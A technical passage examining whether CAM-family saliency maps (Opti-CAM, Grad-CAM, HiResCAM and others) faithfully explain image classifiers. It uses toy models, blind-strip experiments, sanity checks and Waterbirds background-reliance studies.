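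Opti-CAM does not lead in confidence in every test. In an outside test on chest X-rays, *CF-CAM* (2025) reports a loss of 29.4% for Opti-CAM and 27.9% for Score-CAM. Because Opti-CAM searches for high scores, a loss that large suggests that the search stopped early or had unsuitable settings. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had to adjust the learning rate and the number of steps for their own network before Opti-CAM gave a low loss. *CF-CAM* also criticises Opti-CAM for leaving a diseased part of the left lung dark, but the classifier may not have used that part.

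### Objects and their surroundings

Opti-CAM's weak score for locating objects may not be a defect. Zhang and colleagues argue that locating an object and interpreting a classifier are not necessarily the same task, because a classifier may also use the context. To show this, they tested VGG16, another standard convolutional classifier, using the box around each object as a saliency map. They first kept the inside of the box and hid the rest of the image, then hid the inside and kept the rest.

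| What stays visible | Average loss of confidence | Images where confidence rises |
|---|---|---|
| Everything inside the box | 67.2% | 9.2% |
| Everything outside the box | 44.0% | 16.3% |
| Opti-CAM's map | 1.4% | 92.5% |
| Opti-CAM's map, inside the box only | 62.5% | 18.6% |
| Opti-CAM's map, outside the box only | 34.8% | 47.1% |

The box itself therefore preserves the classifier's confidence poorly, even though it locates the object perfectly. The part of Opti-CAM's map outside the box preserves confidence better than the part inside, and on nearly half the images it raises confidence above the original level.

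This supports the claim that a map can locate the object well and still leave out evidence the network responds to. I don't think it shows that VGG16 relies more on surroundings than on objects.

Keeping only the box surrounds the object with a hard-edged black frame, and blacking out the box leaves a black rectangle in the middle of the scene. VGG16 was not trained on either kind of image, so some of the drop in confidence may come from the black areas themselves.

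### A bird, some water and some clutter

A small example shows why a search for confidence tends to keep the background. Suppose a photograph consists of a bird, some water and some clutter on the shore, and that each adds a fixed amount to the logit for "waterbird": +1 for the bird, +2 for the water and −1 for the clutter. A free mask can set the visibility of each part, $m_b$, $m_w$ and $m_c$, anywhere between 0 and 1. The logit and the confidence are then

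$$s = m_b + 2m_w - m_c, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The whole photograph has a logit of 2 and a confidence of 0.88. The bird alone gets a confidence of 0.73, and the bird with the water gets 0.95. Showing more water always raises the logit and showing more clutter always lowers it, so the best mask shows all of the bird and the water and hides the clutter. Nothing in the search favours the bird, which adds half as much to the logit as the water.

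Suppose instead that a classifier relies almost entirely on the bird, with contributions of +2 for the bird, +0.1 for the water and −0.1 for the clutter. The whole photograph again gets 0.88. The best mask is also the same as before, with the water at full strength, because the water still raises the logit slightly and there is no penalty for showing it.

| What stays visible | Classifier that relies on water | Classifier that relies on the bird |
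|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Bird alone | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Bird and water (the best mask) | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Bird and clutter (only the water removed) | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The two classifiers give the photograph the same confidence and the same map, although the water contributes twenty times as much in one as in the other. In a sum like this, the best mask shows the sign of each contribution but not its size. A part that contributes exactly zero can take any value in the mask, since it doesn't affect the score. Removing the water reveals the difference between the classifiers (last row), lowering one's confidence to about 50% and barely changing the other's.

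### What feature maps, area limits and smoothness change

Opti-CAM cannot set the three parts freely. If one feature map responds only to the bird, another only to the water and a third only to the clutter, Opti-CAM can still reach the same best mask by giving equal weight to the first two maps and almost none to the third. The water is then fully bright for both classifiers.

Real feature maps often overlap. Suppose the only one that responds to the bird has a value of 1 on the bird and 0.6 on the water, and that the bird now adds 2 to the class logit when fully visible, while the water subtracts 0.1. Keeping this feature map gives a logit of 2 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 1.94, which is far higher than the logit without it. The water therefore appears at 0.6 on the saliency map, as if it supported the class, although it lowered the logit. Its brightness comes from the feature map rather than from its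 effect on the prediction. Overlap of this kind can also highlight regions that a network cannot use, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues found for Opti-CAM.

The restriction to feature maps keeps Opti-CAM from drawing fine patterns like the swirls on the cup. But its formula doesn't favour small masks, and Zhang and colleagues note that its maps are more spread out than those of other methods.

With an area penalty, the size of a part's contribution affects whether the mask keeps it. Suppose the bird fills 20% of the photograph, the water 50% and the clutter 30%, and the mask is penalised by $\lambda$ times the fraction of the image it keeps. The best mask then keeps a part only if its contribution divided by its area is more than $\lambda$. For the classifier that relies on water, that ratio is 1/0.2 = 5 for the bird and 2/0.5 = 4 for the water. For the classifier that relies on the bird, the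 ratios are 10 and 0.2. With $\lambda = 1$, the mask keeps the water for the first classifier and drops it for the second, which is what a user would want. With $\lambda = 4.5$, it drops the water for both, even though the water contributes twice as much as the bird to the first classifier. This happens because the penalty favours compact evidence and backgrounds are usually large.

Fong and colleagues' smallest-mask rule avoids the need to choose $\lambda$. This example assumes that each part's contribution is spread evenly over its area and that blurring removes it completely. For the classifier that relies on the bird, the bird alone reaches the original logit of 2, so the smallest sufficient mask covers 20% of the image and contains no water. The other classifier needs the bird and half the water, or 45% of the image. The masks now correctly include water only for the second classifier,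 but they still understate its reliance on water because the rule selects only enough of the image to match the original score.

Fixing the mask's area without looking at the score can mislead. If the mask has to cover 50% of the image, it includes water for both classifiers, because the bird fills less than half the image. But as the mask grows from 20% to 50%, the logit rises from 1 to 2.2 for the classifier that relies on water, and only from 2 to 2.06 for the other.

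Smoothness penalties, by contrast, discourage sharp mask edges, which can create outlines that were not in the photograph. The network may respond to those outlines. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) measures this with a "hallucination score", the number of edges that appear only after masking, divided by the number in the original image. Its own method, which masks a mathematical representation of the image instead of the pixels, scored much lower than pixel masks without a smoothness constraint.

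A smooth mask cannot follow the outline of the bird exactly. In Fong and colleagues' construction, a fully visible pixel also keeps its neighbours partly visible, so a rim of water around the bird would stay on the map regardless of what the water contributes.

### Should the map show the water?

People who use these masks can defend a highlighted background by arguing that if the water raises the score, a faithful map should show it. Zhang and colleagues take this view, saying that a network's decision depends on context as well as on the object. Eshghi and colleagues likewise note that a faithful map can reveal an unwanted shortcut.

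The best example comes from Fong and Vedaldi. For a photograph that the network classified as "chocolate sauce", their mask marked a spoon rather than the jar of sauce one might have expected. Blurring the spoon by hand lowered the score more than blurring the jar, which supported the mask. They then looked through some of ImageNet's chocolate sauce pictures and found that spoons did seem to be more common than jars, a correlation they had not expected.

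An example in Wang and colleagues' paper is weaker. A network classified a picture labelled "bicycle" as "person", and the Score-CAM map for "person" marked the person. Wang and colleagues attribute the error to the many people in the bicycle training pictures, but a map for "person" should mark a person whether or not the training data had that bias.

The reply to this defence is that a masked photograph is a new input. Whatever raises confidence there need not have produced the original decision. Suppose that clutter on the shore switches off a network's water detector:

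$$s = 2m_b + \mathrm{ReLU}(2m_w - 2m_c)$$

On the full photograph the ReLU term is zero, so the logit of 2 comes entirely from the bird, and removing the water doesn't change it. But if the mask hides the clutter, the water detector switches on and the logit rises to 4, which gives a confidence of 0.98. The mask that maximises confidence therefore keeps the water, even though the water had no effect on the original answer. A developer might still want to know that the network can respond to water, but the map would be wrong as an explanation of this photograph's label.

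Masked images, like other edited images, may also be unlike the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) develops this objection for text classifiers and argues that explanations should use altered inputs that still resemble the training data. It also proposes several search methods. Fong and Vedaldi had a similar worry in 2017, when they said they wanted to describe networks under normal operating conditions.

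It is harder to tell whether a surprising effect is an error. In *A Novel Visual Interpretability for Deep Neural Networks by Optimizing Activation Maps*, Zhang, Rao and Yang describe a photograph that a network classified as "catamaran" with a score of 0.521 and as "pirate" with 0.068. Gradually removing the region marked for "pirate" had a large effect on the catamaran score. They call the region irrelevant to the catamaran and treat the effect as misleading. But their judgement is based on what a catamaran is, and the network may well have used the region anyway. If it did, the effect is real, even if it seems implausible.

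### A confidence of 0.62 that becomes 0.92

Recent work tries to tie the mask more closely to the original decision. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) trains a small network to produce a mask that keeps the classifier's internal responses close to those on the full photograph. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) builds on this method. It trains the mask generator from scratch for each image and also penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs on the full and masked photographs. Other terms in its formula favour small, smooth masks with values of 0 or 1. Another requires the label to stay the same when random noise replaces the hidden pixels, which makes it less likely that a black surround alone explains the result.

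Even so, confidence often rises a lot. A classifier gave a photograph of a jackfruit a confidence of 0.62, and gave the masked version, which kept a patch of the fruit's texture, 0.92. The weights in the formula help explain this. Besides the penalty for a changed output, it includes a reward for confidence in the predicted label. For the jackfruit, the reward had a weight of 5 and the penalty a weight of 0.54. If $q$ is the confidence on the masked photograph, and the other classes keep their relative shares, these two terms together are lowest at

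$$q = \frac{5 + 0.54\times 0.62}{5+0.54} \approx 0.96$$

So the formula pulls the confidence towards 0.96, even though the original was 0.62. The other terms also affect the result, but matching the original output is a minor part of the objective.

Suhail and colleagues describe their masks as faithful and as preserving the model's decision. The masks do preserve the label, but they can change the confidence. In one example, a mask that kept about 5% of a photograph of a dog raised the confidence from 0.26 to 0.53, which they attribute to switching off irrelevant background pixels. If those pixels had been irrelevant, switching them off would have left the confidence at 0.26. Either the original background lowered the confidence or the blank one raised it. In both cases the mask leaves out part of the reason the original confidence was so low.

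A rise in confidence doesn't show that the answer is right. One classifier mistook a charger for a radio with a confidence of 0.28, and masking out the background raised its confidence in that wrong answer to 0.91.

The user's settings also affect whether the mask includes background. In the comparison with Grad-CAM, the weight on the area penalty ranged from 5.3 for the jackfruit to 80 for a window shade. Suhail and colleagues present this control as an advantage, and show masks that range from a small patch to an entire dog depending on the weights. One of these masks includes a dog's leash, which they interpret as a shortcut. They may be right, but a different area weight might have dropped the leash, so the shortcut is better treated as a hypothesis. It could be tested by removing the leash from the full photograph and measuring how the classifier's output changes.

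The objection matters more when the parts of an image interact strongly. When the logit is close to a sum of the parts' contributions, anything that raises the score in a masked photograph also raised it in the original. Kirichenko and colleagues found roughly this pattern for birds and backgrounds on Waterbirds, which supports the defence for that dataset. If a free mask keeps the lake in such a case, the lake probably did raise the "waterbird" score, though perhaps by as little as the 0.1 in the example.

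## Maps that mark regions the network cannot use

CAM methods can also colour parts of an image that had no effect on the score. This can happen because most of them give each feature map one weight for the whole image, even if the later layers use only part of that map.

A feature map with two cells is enough to show the error. Suppose both cells have an activation of 3, and the network computes the logit by multiplying the first activation by 1 and the second by 0, then adding the results. The logit is 3, all of it from the first cell. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average gradient, (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, so it assigns 1.5 to each cell, including the one that contributes nothing. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own cell, so it assigns 3 to the first cell and 0 to the second.

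| | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 3 |
| Outgoing weight | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| HiResCAM | 3 | 0 |

Averaging the gradients can also hide a cell that the network uses. If two cells have activations of 3 and 1 and outgoing weights of 1 and −1, the logit is 2, but the average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM's map is blank.

### Which networks have the problem

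Draelos and Carin, in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, prove that HiResCAM is exact for networks with a single fully connected layer after the last feature maps. That layer has a separate weight for every cell of the maps, so the logit is a sum of weights times activations, plus a constant. HiResCAM's values (before ReLU) are the terms of that sum, grouped by position. They offer no guarantee for either HiResCAM or Grad-CAM on networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG16.

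Many newer networks, including ResNets, average each feature map before the final layer, as the original CAM requires, so averaging the gradients loses no information. Draelos and Carin show that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer of these networks. Most Waterbirds experiments use ResNet-50, whose standard Grad-CAM maps cannot contain the two-cell error, though maps taken from an earlier layer can. Score-CAM and Opti-CAM don't have this guarantee, because they choose their weights by masking the image instead of using the network's own.

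To compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM where their maps differ, Draelos and Carin removed the averaging step from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 and trained both on PASCAL VOC, which has 20 object classes. In every class, Grad-CAM's maps differed from the locations the networks used, and birds had the second-largest gap in both networks. HiResCAM's gap was necessarily zero because its formula also defined the locations used.

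Crowd workers then compared 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had made which. For birds, they judged Grad-CAM's map to be more focused on the bird 61% of the time and HiResCAM's 26% of the time, although Grad-CAM's map was further from the network's calculation.

### A network with a blind strip

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that Grad-CAM can highlight parts of an image that have no effect on a network's output. Their proof uses a small, untrained network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each block of cells, and one fully connected layer. They set all the weights from the bottom half of the feature maps to zero, so the bottom half of the image, apart from a narrow border, cannot affect the logit. They drew the remaining weights at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM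 value is positive wherever the image is not completely black, including in the bottom half.

"Expected" here means averaged over random draws of the weights, so the theorem is weaker than it may sound. In such a network, the weighted sum at a cell in the unseen half is as likely to be negative as positive. ReLU turns the negative sums into zeros, so the average is positive, but a given cell in the unseen half would still be dark in about half of such networks.

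The theorem also doesn't cover trained networks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite research in which some networks stay close to their starting weights during training, but they then tested a trained network. They defend the restriction to one linear layer by saying this design has been dominant since ResNet. But a ResNet averages each feature map before that layer, so it cannot ignore half of a map in this way.

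The experiment used a modified VGG16 whose last feature maps were 14 by 14 cells, with the connections from the bottom nine rows permanently cut. Cells in the top five rows respond to patches that extend well down the image, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, could not affect the output. After training on ImageNet, the network's top five predictions included the right label for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the cut.

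They then made two sets of 100 test images, with one animal in the visible part of each image and another of the same kind in the blind strip. For the first set, they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another with the same label. For the second, they prompted an image generator for pictures of one animal stacked on top of another.

They scored each map by squaring its values, dividing the sum of the squares in the blind strip by the sum for the whole map, and taking the square root. The score is therefore not the share of the colour that falls in the strip. An even map would score about 49, although the strip covers only 24% of the image. The last column of the table converts the scores for the first set into a rough brightness, treating the strip and the rest of the image as each evenly lit.

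| Method | Score, joined photographs | Score, generated images | Brightness of the strip relative to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 | 36% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 | 38% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 | 41% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 | 43% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 | 53% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 | 61% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 | 107% |

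Every method except HiResCAM coloured the strip. Eigen-CAM, which draws the main pattern shared by the feature maps regardless of class, made it slightly brighter than the rest. Opti-CAM came second to last. The strip cannot change the score that Opti-CAM maximises, so it gets whatever brightness the chosen feature maps have there.

These scores probably overstate the error for ordinary photographs. An animal of the same kind in the strip activates the feature maps that matter for the class, and a strip of bare sand would likely have received less colour. The results also varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on the joined photographs. Still, the network had no way to use the strip, so the colour there cannot mark a feature that the network used and people had overlooked.

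HiResCAM's perfect score follows from the design, since a cut connection has a gradient of zero. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that its maps are dark over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% cannot affect the network's output. Pixels in between can affect the logit through cells higher up, and HiResCAM attributes their effect to those cells' positions. Its guarantee therefore applies only to cells of the feature maps and does not extend to pixels in the photograph.

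### Why passing a randomisation test is not enough

An older way to test saliency maps is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether the maps change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two versions. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, although its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. If a map looks the same for the original network and the randomised one, it cannot explain what the original learned.

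Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back to the pixels, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's output by a Grad-CAM map. Their maps hardly changed when the network's weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no classifier. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, although on one index of structural similarity, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

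Adebayo and colleagues presented the tests as a way to rule methods out, and the two-cell example shows why passing them is only weak evidence that a map is correct. If random weights of −0.4 and 0 replace 1 and 0, the average gradient becomes −0.2 and Grad-CAM's map goes blank. The map has changed completely, so Grad-CAM passes, but the original map was still wrong about the second cell. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passes these tests but still colours the strip their network cannot use.

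Researchers still use the tests. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports the correlation between pixel rankings in the original maps and in maps from a randomised network, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was 1.000 for Eigen-CAM, 0.920 for LayerCAM, 0.683 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.487 for XGrad-CAM. Eigen-CAM also scored poorly on the blind strip, and these two failures are good reason not to use it to explain a classifier.

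*AgroVisNet* (2026) supports its maps of diseased leaves with a randomisation test. Randomising the top of the network made the Grad-CAM maps almost uniform, and the paper fairly concludes that the original maps' focus comes from the learned weights. But a map can depend on the learned weights and still mark a patch of leaf that the network didn't use.

### Maps that barely change with the class

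A map that explains why a classifier chose "waterbird" over "landbird" should differ from the map for "landbird". Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested this on photographs that four networks had classified correctly. For each photograph, they made one map for the network's first choice and one for its second, took the brightest 5% of pixels in each, and measured the overlap. They then tested whether the median overlap was below half.

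In a test of whether maps distinguish between classes, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet, only Score-CAM and the study's own method, CASE, passed. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM failed, and Grad-CAM also failed on VGG-19 and ConvNeXt. On DenseNet-201, every method passed when the maps came from the last convolutional layer, but only Score-CAM and CASE passed when they came from the normalisation layer after it. The choice of layer, which users often leave to the software, can therefore determine whether the maps distinguish between classes.

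The maps for a network's first two choices can overlap without error, because the two are often similar animals and the same fur or feathers may support both. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, two blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. The network's weights for the two species are so similar that Grad-CAM produces almost identical maps, both covering the body. Each map reasonably shows what raised that species' logit, but neither shows why the network chose the Blue Grosbeak over the Grandala.

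Overlaying a map on the image can hide the problem. In a study of silicon wafers, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found that Grad-CAM overlays seemed to vary with the type of defect mostly because the wafer showed through a translucent blob that hardly moved.

Both 2025 papers propose comparing classes directly. Finer-CAM computes the gradient of the target logit minus a fraction of a similar class's logit, so shared features largely cancel out. On the CUB birds, the researchers hid the 5% of pixels that were brightest in each map and measured how much more confidence fell for the right species than for the most similar one. The difference was 0.101 with Grad-CAM and 0.112 with Finer-CAM, a small improvement.

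CASE finds the three classes the network most often confuses with the target, averages their gradients, and removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction. It was the only method to pass the overlap test on all four networks. But CASE removes shared features by design, so low overlap is weak evidence that its maps are faithful. When Williamson and colleagues hid the brightest pixels on VGG-19, confidence fell by 0.132 for CASE, 0.147 for Score-CAM and 0.154 for LayerCAM. They suggest the features that distinguish a class are not always the ones that most affect the network's confidence in it.

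### The same predictions with different maps

Even the original CAM, on a network where its arithmetic is exact, can change when the network's predictions do not. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves every confidence unchanged. Oh and Noh point out in *Beyond Softmax* that if every class's weight for one feature map goes up by the same amount, the predictions stay exactly the same, but that feature map becomes brighter in every class's map.

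The toy network, which has one feature map for ripples and one for a beak, classifies a sparrow on a lake as a waterbird with 82% confidence. The table shows the effect of raising both ripple weights by 1 or lowering both by 1.5.

| Ripple weights (waterbird, landbird) | Logits (waterbird, landbird) | Confidence in "waterbird" | Map for "waterbird" | Map for "landbird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −0.5 | 1.5 and 0 | 82% | Lake bright | Lake dark, sparrow bright |
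| 2 and 0.5 | 3.5 and 2 | 82% | Lake bright | Lake dim, sparrow bright |
| −0.5 and −2 | −1.5 and −3 | 82% | Blank | Lake dark, sparrow bright |

The three networks would classify every photograph the same way, and in all of them ripples raise the waterbird score relative to the landbird score. Yet the second network's "landbird" map colours the lake, and the third's "waterbird" map leaves it dark. Colour on a single class's map therefore doesn't show that a region contributed to the prediction of that class over the other.

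The size of this distortion in practice depends on how the network was trained. With plain gradient descent on the softmax loss, the updates to a feature map's weights sum to zero across the classes, so the average of those weights stays at its random starting value unless the usual penalty on large weights shrinks it towards zero. The extreme shifts in the table are possible, but training does not push networks towards them.

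Oh and Noh's remedy is to add a second output layer, trained with a separate yes-or-no label for each class, while the rest of the network stays fixed. The original layer still makes the prediction, but the map is computed from the new one. On CUB with ResNet-50, this reduced the average loss of confidence on the masked image from 46.4% to 19.1% for Grad-CAM. But for CAM on a dataset of cars with VGG-16, the loss grew from 31.5% to 43.6%. A more basic objection is that the map now describes a layer that did not make the prediction.

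For Waterbirds, a simpler repair is to map the waterbird logit minus the landbird logit. The ripple weight in that difference is 1.5 in all three toy networks, so their maps are identical. Finer-CAM can also map this difference, but by default it subtracts only 60% of the other logit, which leaves 40% of any shift in place.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Some of the strongest negative results about explanations concern a different family of methods. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that give each input feature a number and have two properties. The first is completeness, which means that the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output on a baseline, such as a black image. The second is linearity, which means that if the model adds up separate functions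 of each feature, each feature gets the number it would get on its own. The widely used methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Suppose a model's output depends only on how visible the water is, from 0 to 1, and the water is fully visible in the photograph. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 2. Model B's output reaches 2 when the water is half visible and then stays flat. With a baseline of no water, any complete method assigns the water a score of 2 in both models. But dimming the water slightly lowers A's output and leaves B's unchanged, so a user cannot tell from the score which model is sensitive to a small change.

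Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens for any pair of local behaviours a user might want to tell apart, provided the class of models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks. A test based only on the feature's number can't be guaranteed to beat random guessing. One corollary covers tests for spurious features, which check whether changing a feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, alters the output. The theorem assumes that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. In the example, the number 2 correctly gives the effect of removing the water entirely.

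The theorem does not directly apply to CAM methods. The original CAM comes closest, since the average of its cells equals the logit apart from a constant. But those cells belong to feature maps, and the step from feature maps to the logit is linear, which is too simple for the theorem to apply. After the software applies ReLU, rescales the map and stretches it over the pixels, the values no longer add up to the change in output. Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Opti-CAM are not complete in general either.

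Methods that the theorem does not cover can also be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues tested plain gradients and two other such methods, and on images all of them did about as well as random guessing. But these tests changed one pixel at a time, so they provide little evidence about whether a map can identify something as large as a lake. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times on altered inputs. For the lake, that means changing the water repeatedly and recording the waterbird and landbird logits.

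A heatmap that highlights the water in a Waterbirds image does not by itself prove that the classifier used the water. If the heatmap comes from Grad-CAM at the last layer of ResNet-50, it does show that the cells over the water added to the waterbird logit. But those cells may have been responding to the bird next to them, or may have added just as much to the landbird logit.

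## Do saliency maps track background reliance on Waterbirds?

Papers that propose a fix for background shortcuts often show pairs of saliency maps. In each pair, the map highlights the background for a network trained the ordinary way and the bird for a network trained with the new method. This suggests that the network trained with the new method relies less on the background, but how strong this evidence is depends on how the researchers chose the photographs.

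*UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin, 2024) shows Grad-CAM maps for Waterbirds test images that it describes as randomly selected, plus some that a model with ordinary training misclassified. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for removing background information from a network's features. It also shows a few maps, but the section that presents them doesn't say how the photographs were chosen. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) compares maps for one Waterbirds photograph, which a model with ordinary training misclassified and a model trained with the paper's method classified correctly.

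Random selection is the best of these, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate of how common the pattern is. If eight randomly chosen photographs all show it, up to 31% of the test set could still lack it (the 95% upper limit).

Photographs that a network misclassifies after ordinary training are more misleading. When the network classifies a landbird on a lake as a waterbird, the lake probably outweighed the bird. The map for that answer will therefore tend to highlight the lake, regardless of what the maps show for photographs the network classifies correctly.

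The two maps may also be for different classes. ExMap computes a map for whichever class the network predicts, so if the printed maps follow that procedure, one is for the wrong class and the other is for the right one. For a single photograph, the toy network's maps in the first section highlighted the lake for "waterbird" and the sparrow for "landbird". When the two logits are close, a small change in the weights can flip the prediction, and therefore the map, even if the network relies on the lake almost as much as before.

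### Overlap with the bird across many networks

Scoring the maps over a whole test set avoids the problem of choosing photographs. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) did this in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* for every network they trained on Waterbirds. They made the maps with DeepLiftShap, a fast approximation to SHAP, and measured the maps' overlap with the bird as the area under the precision-recall curve.

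To compute this score, a program ranks the pixels by map value, highest first, and works down the list. At each point it calculates what share of the pixels so far lie on the bird and how much of the bird they cover. A map that ranks every bird pixel above every background pixel scores 100. A random ranking scores about the percentage of the image that the bird fills.

Chang and colleagues split the test set into 2,897 photographs with the usual pairing of bird and background and 2,897 with the pairing swapped. Across their networks, differences in overlap accounted for 0.4% of the variation in accuracy on the usual pairings (R² = 0.004) and only 8% on the swapped ones (R² = 0.08), even though the background is misleading there.

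The table shows some of the training methods in the comparison. The saliency penalty increases the loss by the squared gradient of the correct class's logit at each background pixel. A second method adds photographs to the training set in which a generative model has painted over the bird, and trains the network not to give them the original label. A third keeps the bird and fills the background with random noise.

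| Training | Overlap, swapped pairings | Accuracy, usual pairings | Accuracy, swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.8 | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| Weak saliency penalty | 55.0 | 98.4% | 77.6% |
| Strong saliency penalty | 57.7 | 97.6% | 72.4% |
| Bird painted over | 48.4 | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Background replaced with noise | 50.6 | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| All three methods combined | 50.2 | 94.8% | 90.6% |

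The strong penalty produced the best overlap and the lowest accuracy on swapped pairings. Combining the methods raised accuracy on those pairings by 14.5 points but overlap by only 1.4.

Accuracy is an imperfect measure of background reliance because it can also improve when a network gets better at recognising birds. Chang and colleagues measured reliance more directly on ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. They gave each object a background from the next class on the list and recorded how much the network's confidence in the background's class rose.

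The rise was 10.1 percentage points after ordinary training, 9.2 after training with scrambled backgrounds, and 7.4 after training with painted-over objects. Yet overlap on these images was higher with scrambled backgrounds (61.6) than with painted-over objects (58.7), so ranking these two methods by their maps would put them in the wrong order for background reliance. Across all the networks, though, overlap predicted accuracy on these images better than it had on Waterbirds, with an R² of 0.4.

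### Varying the bias in the training data

Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, got a much more favourable result on Waterbirds by changing the training data. They trained ResNet-18 networks on versions in which the background matched the bird 50% to 100% of the time, and averaged the results over 20 networks. Their mask score compares a Grad-CAM map $M$ with the outline of the bird $B$, after scaling each so that its cells add up to one:

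$$\text{mask score}=\frac{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,B_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\big(\tfrac{M_{ij}+B_{ij}}{2}\big)^2}$$

The score is 1 if the map and the outline are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. Suppose an image has four cells and the bird fills one. A map with half its weight on the bird and half on one other cell scores 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. A map spread evenly over all four cells scores 0.57.

As the share of matching backgrounds rose from 50% to 100%, worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21% and the mask score from 0.72 to 0.42. The maps moved towards the background as the shortcut became stronger. But in relative terms accuracy fell by 74% and the score by 42%, which does not support the claim by Serianni and colleagues that the two declines are almost exactly proportional.

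Low scores are also hard to interpret. If the bird fills 15% of the picture, an even map scores 0.41, so a score of 0.42 may mean that the map highlights the bird and the background about equally.

The link did not carry over to CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Across 17 attributes, such as lipstick and eyeglasses, the mask score did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy.

Serianni and colleagues also retrained networks with different correlations between hair and gender. For wavy hair, the overlap between the hair map and the gender map changed with the correlation. For blond hair, the overlap stayed the same, which they attribute to an unlabeled factor. Alternatively, the network's reliance on gender may have changed without the maps showing it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a measure of reliance that does not come from the maps.

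### Noise on the object and noise on the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, had such a measure. They built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the objects, and added random noise to either the object or the background of the test images. If $a_{\text{obj}}$ and $a_{\text{bg}}$ are a network's accuracies with noise on the object and on the background, and $\bar a$ is their average, its relative foreground sensitivity is

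$$\text{RFS}=\frac{a_{\text{bg}}-a_{\text{obj}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so the score runs from −1 to 1. A network with 60% accuracy under noise on the object and 80% under noise on the background scores 0.2/0.6 = 0.33.

The networks differed widely on this measure. ResNets trained to resist adversarial examples were much less sensitive to the object, relative to the background, than ordinary ResNets. But when Moayeri and colleagues marked the areas where the Grad-CAM map reached at least half its maximum, those areas overlapped with the object to a similar degree for all kinds of network. They conclude that saliency maps may not fully show what a network is sensitive to.

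Adding noise to the background is also an imperfect measure of background reliance, because it tests whether a network tolerates the noise, not whether it uses what the background depicts.

The maps were more helpful for finding possible cases of background reliance. Moayeri and colleagues sorted photographs by how much brighter the map was on the object than on the background, and looked at those with the smallest difference. They found maps that highlighted water around ships, and branches and feeders around birds. Because they selected the most extreme cases, these examples suggest what to test but cannot show how common background reliance is.

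### Photographs that break the pattern

Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024) compared groups of photographs instead of networks in *ViG-Bias*. Their classifier predicted whether people in CelebA had blond hair, which correlates with being a woman in that dataset. They outlined the hair and the face in each photograph and kept the parts of the Grad-CAM map above 0.7, a threshold they chose by eye. The map overlapped more with the face, the spurious region, in photographs that didn't fit this correlation than in those that did.

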